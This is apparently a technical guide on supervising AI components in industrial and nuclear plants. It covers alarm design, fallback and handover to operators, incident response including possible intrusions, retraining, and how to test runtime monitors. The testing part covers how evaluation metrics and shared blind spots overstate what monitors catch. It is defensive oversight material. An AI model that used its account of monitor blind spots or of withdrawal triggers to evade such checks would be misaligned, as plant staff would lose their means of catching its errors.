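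A combined score can detect small shifts in many signals at once. A program calculates how many standard deviations each of the 20 signals is from its baseline average, squares these numbers and adds them up. The total averages 20 in healthy running, and a limit of about 57 gives one false alarm a month if the signals are independent. If all 20 signals shifted by 1.5 standard deviations, the score would detect it in about a minute and a half, whereas separate 4.9-sigma limits would take about two and a half hours. But if a single signal shifted by five standard deviations, the separate limits would detect it in two minutes, while the score would take six or seven. Like the MMD test, the score doesn't show which signal moved, so the program should also list the largest contributions.

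When signals are grouped, ten thermometers that respond to the same river set off one alarm instead of ten. But a second fault in the group makes no sound if the alarm is already active, so the alarm should sound again when another signal in the group goes into alarm.

Stopping the pump would change most of its 20 signals at once and could cause an alarm flood. *Applying Alarm Management* (Alford, 2019) describes state-based alarming, which changes limits or silences alarms when the plant starts up, shuts down or loses a machine. This works only if the software tracks the plant's state correctly. If it records a running pump as stopped, it will silence that pump's alarms.

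EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024) also covers deadbands, which stop an alarm from repeating while a signal hovers around the alarm limit. With a 2-degree deadband, an alarm that sounds at 87 degrees clears only below 85. However, the alarm then stays on the screen longer after the problem has passed.

### Four levels of alarm

An alarm can trigger a log entry, a review by engineers, a warning to the operator or the automatic withdrawal of the AI component. The right response depends on who can act on the problem and how soon they must act.

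Withdrawing an AI component automatically is suitable when the check that triggers it is very rarely wrong and the plant is safe without the component. Withdrawing the hypothetical pump model only removes some advice from a screen, but if an AI component controlled equipment directly, a needless withdrawal could disturb the process. However, CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC note that people may have less time to respond to faults as autonomy increases, which strengthens the case for automatic action. CISA wants plants to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for example when outputs fall below performance or safety requirements.

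The invented plant could assign its monitors like this:

| Monitor | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detector for unfamiliar inputs | Record, with a note beside the forecast | It may raise 14 false alarms a day |
| Share of recommended inspections that find nothing | Record, with a monthly summary | One needless inspection proves little |
| Drift tests, and the betting test on forecast errors | Engineering review | The cause may take days to find |
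| Speed reversals, and trips of other equipment | Engineering review | The operator cannot correct the pattern alone |
| Routine inspection that finds a fault the model missed | Engineering review | Other pumps may have the same fault |
| Unusual logins or data transfers by the model's account | Engineering review by security staff, immediately | An intrusion can develop within hours |
| Two bearing thermometers more than 3 degrees apart | Operator warning | The bearing may really be hot |
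| High vibration, or low flow beyond a possible leak | Operator warning | The plant may need prompt action |
| Failed test of the speed controller, or an unplanned change to it | Operator warning | The speed limits may no longer protect the pump |
| Loss of the monitor's regular signal | Operator warning | The absence of alarms no longer means anything |
| River temperature | Record above 22 degrees; withdrawal above 24; operator warning above 27 | First the forecasts become unproven, then the permitted speeds become unsafe |
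| Old time stamps or missing inputs | Automatic withdrawal | The forecast describes an earlier state of the pump |
| Failed hash or signature check on the model file | Automatic withdrawal, and an alert to security staff | The model is not the approved version |

Higher alarm levels should require different evidence, such as a second thermometer that confirms the first, and not just wider limits. For the 20 signals, a limit of 4.2 sigma would give five false alarms a week, 4.9 one a month, and 5.3 one a year. If a signal's standard deviation is one degree, a bearing that warms by a degree a minute would go from the first limit to the third in just over a minute, leaving engineers and operators almost no time to respond before the withdrawal.

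### When people trust too much or too little

The value of well-chosen limits still depends on how people respond to alarms. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had 80 students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that announced events and recommended actions. The aid was usually right, and the students knew the instruments always were. For the six events the aid failed to announce, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave wrong advice that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

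The students were not trained operators, so these percentages may not apply to a control room. But the experiment shows that, on the cases a good aid gets wrong, people can perform worse with it than with no aid.

Frequent false alarms make people respond to fewer alarms. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), about 90% of participants responded to roughly the same share of alarms as they expected to be true. In the earlier invented pump example, about 9% of the model's recommendations to inspect were right. If an operator acted on a random 9% of them, they would catch about 8% of faulty pump-days, although the model flags 95%.

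The regulators warn that people may become complacent about an AI system or second-guess its every decision. Reactor operators learn to trust their instruments because these are reliable and usually easy to check against one another. An AI component that gives no reasons is harder to check, so the regulators say it may need to show its uncertainty and trigger an alarm when its performance is questionable.

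CISA warns that alarm errors from AI can increase operators' mental load, distract them, and lead to further mistakes and unnecessary downtime. Its fictional assessment of a maintenance tool for a generator requires that false alarms be rare and come with enough context for staff to act. CISA also recommends training staff to check AI outputs against other sensors and their own senses, and to keep up their manual skills.

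More explanation on the screen may not solve the problem. Walker and colleagues surveyed people at a nuclear instrumentation conference about the team's maintenance application. Respondents were likely to be comfortable acting on its recommendations without understanding the algorithm, provided that it gave them enough information. The survey did not test whether they would notice a wrong recommendation. The team proposed a further study comparing decisions made with and without the model's advice.

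### The operator's display or the engineers'

CISA would ideally build tools that monitor an AI system's performance into the displays operators already use, so that everything is in one place. An operator may act on a bad forecast within minutes, so a warning on an engineer's computer in another building would come too late.

HSE's principle that each alarm needs a defined response supports sending alarms to engineers. An operator can do very little at 3 a.m. about a change in the distribution of a flow signal, but an engineer can compare the change with maintenance records in the morning. EEMUA's guide separates alarms from alerts, events and prompts, so a plant has other ways to present information that needs no urgent action. Walker and colleagues built their application to show different levels of detail to different users, and designed one version for staff at a monitoring and diagnostics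 centre.

The operator needs to know whether the output is fit to use, and the engineers need to know why. If the invented pump model's data are 40 minutes old, the operator's display should replace the forecast with "no current forecast". It need not make a sound unless the last forecast was above 85 degrees, in which case the operator may already be acting on it. The drift statistics and error rates belong on the engineers' screen.

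This division fails if nobody reads the engineers' screen. If the engineers are away until 8 a.m. on Monday, a drift alarm at 2 a.m. on Saturday would go unread for 54 hours, and operators would keep using the forecasts in the meantime. The plant therefore needs an engineer on call, or a rule that withdraws the forecasts if nobody has reviewed the alarm within a set time.

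## Responding to an alarm: fallback, diagnosis and return to service

After an alarm, staff have to look after the plant before they look after the AI component. They can work in this order:

1. Put the plant in a safe condition.
2. Withdraw the AI component, or restrict how people may use it.
3. Preserve the records.
4. Find the cause.
5. Correct it.
6. Test the component again.
7. Return it to service in stages.

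Recalibrating or restarting equipment too early can destroy evidence. If a technician recalibrates a thermometer before noting what it read, nobody can later work out how wrong it was. If an engineer restarts the AI computer before copying its memory, the only trace of the fault may disappear. CISA wants plants to add AI failures to their existing safety and incident procedures, and to include ways to bypass or replace the AI component. A night shift then has instructions to follow.

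Staff can sometimes withdraw only some of a model's functions. If the hypothetical pump model misses a fault but still forecasts temperatures accurately, the operator can keep using its forecasts and stop relying on its inspection advice.

### Choosing a fallback

A plant usually has some of these options:

| Fallback | When it suits | When it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the last safe value | The plant is steady and somebody can take over soon | Conditions are changing, or the value came from faulty data |
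| Conventional controller | A simple rule keeps the plant safe, perhaps less efficiently | The controller reads the same faulty sensor |
| Manual operation | The process is slow and operators are in practice | The process changes faster than a person can take over |
| Shutdown | Nothing else keeps the plant within safe limits | Other equipment depends on the machine that stops |

Holding an AI component's last output is safe only while the plant stays in balance. Suppose the component controls the flow into a tank and fails while inflow exceeds outflow by 5 kilograms per second. The imbalance was harmless while the component could correct it, but if the valve stays where it is, a tank with room for 3,000 kilograms overflows in ten minutes.

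In the invented plant, every speed from 90 to 100% is safe while the river is below 27 degrees, so the pump can stay at its last speed through a cool night. If the river were at 26 degrees and rising, the operator would have to prepare for a higher minimum speed. Stopping the pump protects the bearing but takes cooling water away from other equipment, so the operator should start a second pump first if there is time.

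Oil & Gas Journal's *Averting dangers of automated controls* includes a first-hand account of a refinery tower with conventional controls. The tower normally ran at 290 pounds per square inch, and a controller raised the pressure by adding steam to heat the tower. A corrosion inhibitor had plugged both the relief valve and the opening through which the controller sensed the pressure. The high-pressure alarm used the same opening, so it was no help. The narrator switched the steam to manual control and temporarily relied on a gauge on the tower.

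Holding the last steam flow would have been a poor choice, because a controller that senses too little pressure may already be adding too much heat. A backup controller connected to the same opening would have had the same problem. Manual control was a sound fallback because the gauge still read correctly.

### Handing over to a person

CISA wants a failsafe that returns the process to conventional automation or manual operation. Adelard thinks a plant is unlikely to have a conventional system that can do the AI component's job, because a plant that had one would probably have used it instead of AI. The fallback is therefore likely to be manual operation.

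A fallback has to keep the plant safe, but it doesn't have to perform as well as the AI component. For the hypothetical pump, a fixed table based on river temperature can replace the recommended speeds, though the pump will use some extra energy. Routine inspections and vibration surveys can replace the inspection advice. The one-hour forecast has no substitute, so the operator has to watch the current temperature and respond with less warning.

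The French Ministry of Ecology, Sustainable Development and Energy's *Accident Analysis of Industrial Automation* (2015) examined 325 accidents up to 2012 that involved automated control or the lack of it. Among the direct causes, errors by people supervising the process outnumbered component failures. The ministry traces these errors mainly to organisational problems, so a plant can't expect to prevent them by telling operators to be more careful.

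*Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* (Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues, 2025) treats the handover itself as a hazard, whether control passes from machine to person or back. The possible failures it analyzes include a person taking over late, without understanding the state of the plant, or without completing the takeover, and a machine that stops monitoring for trouble before the person has control. It doesn't estimate how often these failures happen.

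In a 2010 incident at Arkansas Nuclear One, an incomplete transfer of control-rod operation from automatic to manual led to excessive reactor power and coolant pressure. The power rose rapidly within about 40 seconds, so an operator would have had very little time to notice and correct the problem.

Engineers should compare the time an operator needs to take over with the time the process allows. Suppose a wrong valve setting takes a process outside its safe limits in six minutes. The operator needs one minute to notice the alarm, four to understand the situation and two to take control. That is a minute too long, so manual operation is not a valid fallback. But if a simple controller can hold the process steady for 15 minutes, the operator has time to take over from it.

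The invented pump model avoids most of this problem because the operator already sets the speed. But an operator who has accepted its recommendations for years may be out of practice at choosing the speed without them. CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI can erode manual skills, and Adelard says operators need to be able to do the task themselves or with conventional tools.

Crews get little practice from real failures. If the plant withdraws the model twice a year and has five shift crews, each crew deals with a withdrawal about once every two and a half years. Withdrawing the model on purpose for one shift per crew every three months would give each crew ten times as much practice. It would also show whether the speed table and the written procedure still work.

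### When to hand control back

CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC want developers to consider when and how control can return to the AI after a person has intervened. They also suggest that training may need to cover restoring the AI as well as taking over from it. For an AI component that controls equipment, a plant could require all of the following:

- The condition that caused the withdrawal has cleared by a set margin and for a set time.
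- Engineers know the cause and have tested the correction.
- The plant is running steadily, with no start-up or major change under way.
- A named person approves the return, and the display shows who or what has control.

The plant could, for example, withdraw the AI component when the river is above 24 degrees and restore it only after six hours below 23. The one-degree margin prevents repeated handovers, much as a deadband stops an alarm from repeating.

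One of the unsafe actions Mascherona and colleagues list is handing control to a machine while the warning signs are still present. An operator may be tempted to do this at the end of a tiring shift, which is a good reason to have somebody else approve the handover.

### From first suspicion to correction

Adelard breaks the handling of an error into eight activities. The last column assigns them to staff in the invented plant.

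| Activity | What happens | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Problem detection | Somebody suspects that something may be wrong | Usually the operator |
| Problem indication | That person tells somebody who can investigate | Operator, to the on-call engineer |
| Error detection | Staff establish that there is an error, perhaps without knowing why | Engineer, with the operator |
| Error indication | Staff report the error to people who can act on it | Engineer, to the security team or supplier if necessary |
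| Error investigation | Staff examine the equipment, records and behaviour of the system | Engineer, or the security team if somebody may have interfered |
| Error explanation | Staff locate the error and identify its cause | Engineer, with the supplier for faults inside the model |
| Error control | Staff stop the error from doing more harm, although it may remain in the system | Operator |
| Error correction | Staff update the system so that the error does not recur | Engineer or supplier, with the plant's approval |

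Operators of a hazardous plant often have to control an error before anyone can explain it, although Adelard puts error control near the end of its list. Withdrawing the hypothetical pump model has little downside, so the operator should be able to do it on suspicion alone. Adelard wants operators to challenge the system even if an investigation then finds nothing wrong. They are less likely to do so if managers treat each groundless concern as a mistake.

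The contract needs to set out the supplier's duties before anything goes wrong. CISA advises plants to require suppliers to report any sign that their AI can give improper advice or act inappropriately. It also says the plant should control when AI features are on or off. If the supplier alone could disable a feature, an operator who had a problem at night would have to wait for the supplier to respond.

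Correcting an error may mean changing more than the part that failed. The French ministry describes an ammonia leak in 1997 that began when a signal falsely indicated that a compressor had stopped. The signal closed a valve. A vessel then filled with liquid ammonia, and the local control system raised no alarm. Replacing the signal relay alone would have left the plant exposed to another false signal. Staff later replaced the relay with a safety mechanism independent of the process controller and added central level control with an alarm.

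### If somebody may have caused the fault

CISA wants incident plans to cover attacks on an AI system as well as ordinary failures. In an attack, making the plant safe still comes first, but staff can't assume that the usual screens are correct, so the operator should use separate instruments, such as the trip's thermometer or a gauge on the pump.

Security staff then contain the problem before diagnosing it. They first check what the plant would lose if they disconnected the AI computer from the network. Disconnecting the invented pump model's computer would remove only some advice, but disconnecting the data server it reads from could blank other displays. After disconnecting the AI computer, staff leave it switched on until they have copied its memory, because some malicious programs leave no file on the disk.

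An engineer who found the wrong scaling on a temperature signal would normally correct it immediately. If nobody can explain the change, the repair also has to wait until the security team has copied the file and its access records, which may show how an intruder got in. The plant should close the supplier's remote connection until the team has ruled it out as the route. Investigators need a good idea of when the intrusion began before anyone restores a backup, so that they can choose one made earlier.

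Sensible triggers for involving the security team include a failed check on the model file, a setting changed without a work order, and two data routes that give different values for the same reading. Treating every odd reading as an attack would overwhelm the team and keep useful tools out of service.

### Why retraining is a plant change

If a sensor has failed or a setting is wrong, staff can fix it without changing the model. Retraining is for cases where the plant itself has changed, as with the different make of bearing in the earlier example.

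Retraining can change a model's behaviour on any input, so test results from the old version don't establish how the new one will behave. Adelard says that new errors may have no obvious link to the change, and that even the order of the training data can significantly affect the result. If repeating the tests reveals new types of error, engineers may have to redo the hazard analysis too.

A new version of a model can score higher overall and still miss faults that the old version caught. Suppose version 2.3 of the invented pump model catches 36 of 40 seeded faults and version 2.4 catches 38. Version 2.4 catches all four faults that 2.3 missed, but misses two that 2.3 caught. If those two were the only tests with a blocked oil line, version 2.4 may have lost the ability to detect that fault. Engineers should compare the versions case by case and investigate every fault that only the old one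 caught.

Engineers should also reserve some tests for the final candidate. Suppose they train 20 candidates, each of which truly catches 90% of faults. If the results are independent, there is about a 26% chance that at least one candidate catches all 40 seeded faults by luck. That perfect score would overstate the candidate's accuracy, so it needs a test on faults that weren't used to choose it.

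The regulators warn that retraining can introduce new biases or cause overfitting, in which a model learns the accidental details of its training data. The new bearing makes this likely because the 43,200 readings the plant has after a month all come from one season, and the older records describe a different bearing. Engineers could limit the new version to the river temperatures recorded since the change, then widen the operating envelope as they collect more data.

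CISA recommends continuously updating models with new plant data to improve their precision. A plant can follow both this advice and Adelard's caution by collecting and checking data all the time but releasing a new version only when the benefit justifies a full set of tests.

Nobody should retrain a model until the cause of the alarm is clear, because readings that were falsified or came from a faulty sensor would distort the new version. Staff should mark the suspect records and keep them for the investigation, but exclude them from training data and every baseline.

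Resetting the baseline can hide a fault just as effectively. Suppose the example pump vibrates at 2.0 millimetres a second when healthy, and an alarm sounds at 0.5 above the baseline. If an engineer resets the baseline to the current reading after each alarm, four resets raise the baseline to 4.0, and no alarm is active even though the vibration has doubled. A reset should require a physical explanation that somebody has checked, such as a new bearing with a measured healthy vibration. Keeping the original baseline on the same chart would make a slow rise visible.

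### Testing again and returning in stages

CISA recommends testing the AI system first on equipment built for testing, then on realistic systems outside production. These can include real hardware, such as a controller connected to a simulated pump. The AI system should go into the working plant for further tests only after enough of this testing.

A new version can run in parallel with the old one while staff see only the old version's outputs. Engineers can then examine the cases where the two differ. If version 2.4 forecasts a temperature of 82 degrees in an hour's time and version 2.3 forecasts 76, the thermometer reading an hour later will show which was closer.

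Adelard describes a "human-in-command" arrangement, in which an AI system performs only specified tasks, and only when somebody asks it to. It suggests this as a possible first phase before a new system gets more autonomy. The same approach suits a return to service. Engineers could see the outputs first, then operators could request a forecast, and finally the routine display would return.

Staff should wait until the plant is steady before they bring back an AI component. In the French ministry's study, more than half the accidents happened outside normal operation, for example during maintenance or restarts. The study doesn't compare the hours spent in each phase, but most continuous plants spend far less time restarting than running, so the risk per hour is probably much higher outside normal operation.

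Each stage needs a way to return to a trusted state, which Adelard wants users to have when the AI may be wrong. A rollback has to restore the model together with its scaling files, alarm limits and baseline, because nobody has tested version 2.3 with version 2.4's scaling. The old version must also still suit the plant. After the bearing change, version 2.3 no longer recommends inspections at the right vibration level, so if version 2.4 is faulty, the safe fallback is the routine inspection schedule.

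A new version also needs its own baseline, and the old one should stay in the records for comparison.

### One alarm from warning to return

In this invented case, the warning that the two bearing thermometers disagree by more than 3 degrees sounds early on a Tuesday.

| Time | What staff find | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 02:10 | The pump model's thermometer averages 76.9 degrees and the trip's thermometer 80.0 | The operator treats 80 as real. The temperature is steady and 15 degrees below the point of damage, so the pump keeps running |
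| 02:14 | All three outputs depend on the suspect thermometer | The operator withdraws the model and sets the speed from the river-temperature table, which gives 95% instead of 96% |
| 02:20 | The on-call engineer copies 60 days of logs, the model file and the alarm settings | Nobody adjusts either thermometer yet |
| 02:45 | A portable thermometer on the bearing reads 80 | The model's thermometer is about 3 degrees low |
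| 03:30 | Security staff find no unexplained logins or changes to settings, and the model file is intact | An attack is unlikely, so the repair can go ahead |
| 09:00 | The difference between the thermometers has grown steadily from zero over 20 days | Engineers mark 28,800 minutes of readings as faulty |
| 11:00 | With the trip's readings in place of the faulty ones, the forecasts are accurate and no fault score reaches 0.5 | The model needs no retraining, and it missed no warning |
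| 14:00 | A technician fits a new thermometer, which agrees with the portable one at two temperatures | Engineers begin the tests |
| 15:00 | The 200 stored inputs give the same outputs as before | The model runs with its outputs hidden from the operator |
| Thursday 15:00 | All 48 hourly forecasts are within 3 degrees | The shift supervisor returns the forecasts to the display |
| The next Thursday | A further week passes without a problem | The speed and inspection recommendations return |

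The security check comes before the repair because someone trying to hide a hot bearing could also lower a reading gradually. Engineers then check whether any harm occurred during the 20 days of low readings. The trip's thermometer read no higher than 86 degrees, so the bearing stayed well below 95.

Forty-eight good forecasts are meant to show that the new thermometer, the data link and the model work together. They are weak evidence of accuracy, but the model hasn't changed, so its earlier test results still apply. Engineers have to recalculate its accuracy for the 20 days from the trip's readings, because both the forecasts and the temperatures used to check them came from the drifting thermometer.

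Retraining the model on the past month of data might have silenced the alarm, but 20 of those 30 days contained low readings, so the new version could have learned to forecast temperatures that were too low. Raising the alarm limit from 3 to 4 degrees would also have silenced the alarm for about six days.

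## Testing the monitors and judging how far safety can rest on them

The thermometer alarm in that example worked because the monitor was running, its inputs were live and its limit was low enough. Engineers need evidence of all three before they rely on a monitor. Years without an alarm don't provide that evidence if few problems occurred in those years.

### Four ways to test a monitor

| Test | Example in the invented plant | Main weakness |
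|---|---|---|
| Replay of past events | Run the monitor on the records leading up to six old bearing faults | There are few events, and they may all be alike |
| Simulated or seeded faults | Add 0.15 degrees a day to the recorded signal of a healthy thermometer | Engineers can only seed faults they have thought of |
| Conditions absent from training | Leave every start-up out of the monitor's training data, then run it on start-ups | The next new condition may give a different result |
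| Loss of the monitor's own inputs | Freeze a signal, cut it off or send old time stamps | The test shows how the monitor handles lost data, not how well it finds faults |

In a replay, engineers set the alarm limits first, then feed in past readings exactly as the monitor would have received them. If the replay includes six past faults and the monitor catches them all, its true miss rate could still be as high as 39% at 95% confidence. Engineers also replay months of healthy operation to measure the false alarm rate.

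Engineers can fill some of the gaps with seeded faults, because they choose each fault's size and speed. If two thermometers agree at the start and one then drifts by 0.15 degrees a day, an alarm set at a 3-degree difference should sound after about 20 days. If it sounds after 27 days, something may be masking the drift, such as a program that keeps resetting the baseline. Warming the real thermometer in a calibration bath is slower, but it tests the sensor, the cable and the monitor together.

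In a condition it has never seen, such as start-up, a learned monitor may raise an alarm every time, or it may accept faulty operation as readily as healthy operation. Engineers therefore need to test it in that condition with deliberately introduced faults as well as without them.

A monitor can appear to be working normally after losing its inputs. If the signals from both thermometers freeze at 74 degrees, the difference between them stays at zero while the bearing heats up. The monitor should then report that it cannot perform its check, and staff should treat that message as a fault. Each test should continue until the right person has received the alarm, because a correct calculation doesn't help if the alarm is never sent.

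### What to measure

Suppose the invented plant tests a vibration monitor on 20 seeded bearing faults and ten healthy months.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Events caught | 18 of 20 |
| Detection delay for the events caught | 9 hours on average, 3 days at worst |
| False alarms | 1.5 a month |
| Dangerous AI errors caught | 2 of 4 |

The first and last rows differ because the pump model had already recommended an inspection for 16 of the 20 faults. The monitor caught all 16 of those, but only two of the four that the model missed. It therefore detected 90% of the faults but only reduced the number that went unnoticed from four to two. The average delay also makes the monitor look better than it is, because it leaves out the two faults that never set off an alarm.

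*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes three measures that make this distinction. Safety gain is the improvement in safety from adding the monitor to the AI component, residual hazard is the danger that remains, and availability cost is the useful operation lost to the monitor's alarms. In the example, the safety gain is two faults, the residual hazard is two faults, and the availability cost is whatever operation the plant loses to the 15 false alarms.

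Engineers need all three figures because a monitor can score perfectly on safety by stopping everything. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) describes the extreme case where the monitor raises a warning for every input, and the neural network is safe but performs badly.

### Training and testing on the same bearing

Published detection rates are often much higher than a monitor is likely to achieve in a plant. One common reason is that researchers split their data at random into training and test sets. If readings are taken every minute, the 14:05 reading may go into the training set and the almost identical 14:06 reading into the test set. The test then measures how well the monitor has memorized its training data more than how well it works on new data.

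*Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (Vieira, Bauler and colleagues, 2025) examined 18 papers from 2025 on diagnosing bearing faults. Eight split the data into training and test sets at random, nine split it by operating condition, such as load, and one did not explain its method. None described keeping all the recordings from each bearing in the same set, so the models could learn which individual bearings were faulty. Seventeen of the papers reported results of at least 97%, and five of those reported 100%.

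Four earlier studies cited by Vieira and colleagues changed the split to reduce this problem, and accuracy fell from nearly 100% to around 40 to 60%. Part of that fall may have occurred because moving bearings into the test set leaves fewer for training.

Vieira and colleagues kept the trained model fixed and changed only the test data to separate the two effects. In one experiment, they simulated 48 bearings with so much random noise that no method could exceed 90.3% accuracy on new ones. Both of their models exceeded that limit when the test included bearings from the training set. This leak also made logistic regression appear better than a simple decision tree, although the tree did better on new bearings once the training set contained at least four bearings.

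In tests on recordings of real bearings from Paderborn University, accuracy was almost 100% for some splits that had the same bearings in the training and test data. When the training and test bearings were separate, the best model had an average AUROC of about 80%. AUROC is the chance that a model scores a random faulty recording higher than a random healthy one, so guessing would give 50%. Because AUROC and accuracy are different measures, subtracting one figure from the other doesn't show how much performance fell.

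On another dataset, catching 90% of faults in a bearing's cage, which holds the balls apart, meant wrongly flagging 46% of the recordings without that fault. For the other three fault types, the false alarm rate was between 6.5% and 9.1%.

Engineers testing a monitor for the invented pump should train it on earlier months and test it on later ones. If the monitor is meant for a whole fleet, the test should include pumps and bearings that were not in its training data.

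### Credit for a lucky guess

Many studies credit a detector with a whole fault if it flags a single reading during that fault, a practice known as point adjustment. *Anomaly Detection for Multivariate Time Series on Large-scale Fluid Handling Plant* (2022) sensibly argues that a detector in a power plant should be judged by whether it caught the event, not by how many readings it flagged. But under point adjustment, one flag during a ten-hour fault counts as 600 correct minutes, while a false alarm counts as one wrong minute, so the method greatly favours guessing.

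Suppose a program flags each minute at random with probability *p*. *TiSAT* (2022) gives the chance that it hits a fault lasting *M* minutes at least once:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*M*

With *p* = 1% and a ten-hour fault, this is 1 − 0.99^600, or 99.8%. Now suppose there are ten such faults in 60,000 minutes of data. The program flags about 60 faulty minutes and 540 healthy ones. Researchers often combine precision and sensitivity into an F1 score:

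F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity ÷ (precision + sensitivity)

The program's F1 is 0.02, a fair score for random guessing. After point adjustment, nearly all 6,000 faulty minutes count as detected, and its F1 rises to 0.96.

*An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) found almost the same score on real data. A random detector scored 0.9613 on WADI, a dataset from a water-distribution test bed, while flagging only 0.17% of the readings. The random detector beat the study's best overall method on WADI and two other datasets.

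Researchers still use point adjustment. *DARTs* (2025) applies it to all its results, including those for two water test beds. *PaAno* (2026) attributes an "illusion of effectiveness" to point adjustment and the tuning of alarm limits.

Calculating precision before the adjustment is a simple remedy, according to *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023). This would lower the random program's F1 from 0.96 to 0.18. Another remedy is to credit only early alarms. If the alarm had to come in the first 30 minutes, the random program would catch each fault only 26% of the time.

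### Limits chosen with hindsight

The random detector on WADI had a second advantage, because the researchers used the alarm limit that gave it the best score. Other studies do the same for the methods they propose. *Beyond Sharing* (2023), for example, tried every possible limit for each machine and reported the highest F1.

Engineers should choose a monitor's alarm limit on one set of records and measure its performance on another. Suppose the highest score on healthy data in the invented plant's test is 4.3 and the lowest score on a fault is 4.4. A limit of 4.35 makes no errors on that test. If a healthy day next year reaches 4.6 and a fault reaches only 4.2, the same limit gives a false alarm and misses the fault.

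Picking the best of several runs has a similar effect. In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) used random detectors to test newer scores designed to replace point adjustment. A single run of a random detector reached 90% of the best real detector's score on at most 11% of the test series. Under one of the newer scores, affiliation-F1, the best of three random runs reached that level on at least a quarter of the series, and the best of 41 did so on 98%. Scores based on precision and sensitivity hardly rose, except on one benchmark. A plant should therefore ask a supplier how many versions it tried before choosing the one it advertises. *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) recommends running random detectors alongside real ones, which takes little effort and exposes a weak score immediately.

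### Too few kinds of fault

Test records can also make faults too easy to find. *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2020) points out that many records end when the machine breaks down, so a rule that always flags the last reading has an excellent chance of being right. Engineers can prevent this by adding records of healthy pumps and ending the records of failed pumps at different points.

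A more serious problem is testing a detector only on the faults it learned from. *A False Sense of Security?* (2022) examined machine-learning detectors of attacks on industrial control systems. Researchers had reported detection rates above 99% for these detectors, but when tested on attack types left out of their training, they detected only 3.2 to 14.7% of attacks for some types.

If the invented plant has records of six fault types, engineers can train the monitor on five, test it on the sixth, and repeat this for each type. The worst of the six results is a better guide to an unfamiliar fault than the average, though the monitor could do even worse on a seventh type.

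### When the AI component and its monitor fail together

Suppose an AI component makes a dangerous error in 1 case in 1,000, and its monitor misses 10% of those errors. If the misses are independent of what caused the error, the rate of dangerous errors that get through is

0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001

or 1 in 10,000. But suppose half the errors arise in conditions that blind the monitor completely. It then misses all of that half and 10% of the rest:

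0.001 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.00055

Now 5.5 in 10,000 get through, because the monitor catches 45% of the dangerous errors instead of 90%. It still performs exactly as before in ordinary conditions.

Improving the monitor's accuracy in ordinary conditions barely helps. Even if it missed only 1% of errors there, about 5 in 10,000 would still get through. Adding a second monitor with the same blind spot gives the same result, however accurate it is elsewhere. A mediocre monitor that works in the first one's blind spot helps far more. If it missed an independent 10% of errors, it would cut the rate to 0.55 in 10,000.

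This kind of blind spot can arise when the AI component and its monitor share sensors or training data, or when the monitor relies on the model's own confidence values.

A test that seeds faults at random in ordinary conditions will not find the conditions in which the AI component and its monitor both fail. Engineers should instead collect the cases that the AI component got wrong and measure how many the monitor caught. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, they would need about 30,000 cases to find 30 errors. They can find more by deliberately creating conditions in which the AI component makes more errors, but then the sample no longer shows how often those conditions occur in the plant.

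### Putting AI failures into a risk calculation

Probabilistic safety assessment combines the failure probabilities of a plant's parts to estimate how often an accident would happen. A dynamic assessment updates the estimate as conditions change. In 2025, Arshadizadeh and colleagues proposed including machine-learning failures in such an assessment, using warnings from SafeML, the drift detector described earlier.

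The example is the simulated convoy, where a neural network reads speed limits from traffic signs. Its reading is one input to a Bayesian network, a set of linked variables, each with a table of probabilities that depend on the variables before it. The other inputs are whether SafeML flagged the image, the vehicle's speed, the distance to the next vehicle and the quality of the sensors. The Bayesian network calculates a probability for each of six states, from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure". In the last state, the vehicle falls back on a simpler form of cruise control.

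Without SafeML, if the vehicle's speed was within the limit that the classifier had read, the assessment gave "fully safe" 42% and "critical ML failure" 4%, whether or not the classifier had read the sign correctly. When SafeML flagged the image, the figures changed to 2% and 54%, although the speed and distance still looked normal.

This shows that a drift warning can change a risk estimate in a sensible direction, but the 54% figure is untested because no experiment compared it with how often flagged readings were wrong. The second experiment had only ten cases, which produced four different sets of probabilities. SafeML flagged eight of the ten cases, including two that the classifier had read correctly, and the researchers acknowledge that it sometimes misses errors. They accept the false alarms because the fallback does not disrupt the convoy, but a plant can't assume the same if its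 fallback is a shutdown.

To use the method, a plant would have to measure how strongly a flag is related to an error. The table gives the probability that an output is dangerous, assuming the earlier rate of 1 dangerous error in 1,000 and a monitor that also flags 1% of sound outputs.

| | Monitor misses an independent 10% | Half the errors blind the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged output** | 8% | 4% |
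| **Unflagged output** | 1 in 10,000 | 5.6 in 10,000 |

A risk calculation that assumed independence would understate the danger of an unflagged output by more than a factor of five. That makes independence the most important assumption in the calculation, and a short test can't check it.

### Relying on a measured monitor or on the surrounding system

*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee* suggests that a neural network is unlikely to meet the standard of traditional safety-critical software by itself, but that a network and a runtime monitor together could support a guarantee. Engineers would measure their combined performance and claim, for example, that no more than 1 dangerous output in 10,000 gets through.

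CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC think most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to give significant assurance. Because nobody can yet quantify an AI component's failure probability, they expect that integrity may have to come from the architecture around it.

Measuring the model and monitor together avoids assuming that they fail independently, but it takes a lot of data. To claim a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, engineers need about 30,000 independent cases in which no dangerous output gets through. At one case an hour, that takes almost three and a half years, and a claim of 1 in a million would take more than 340 years. A new version of the model or the monitor would restart the count. This approach can support modest claims in a stable plant, but not the very low failure rates that a major hazard requires.

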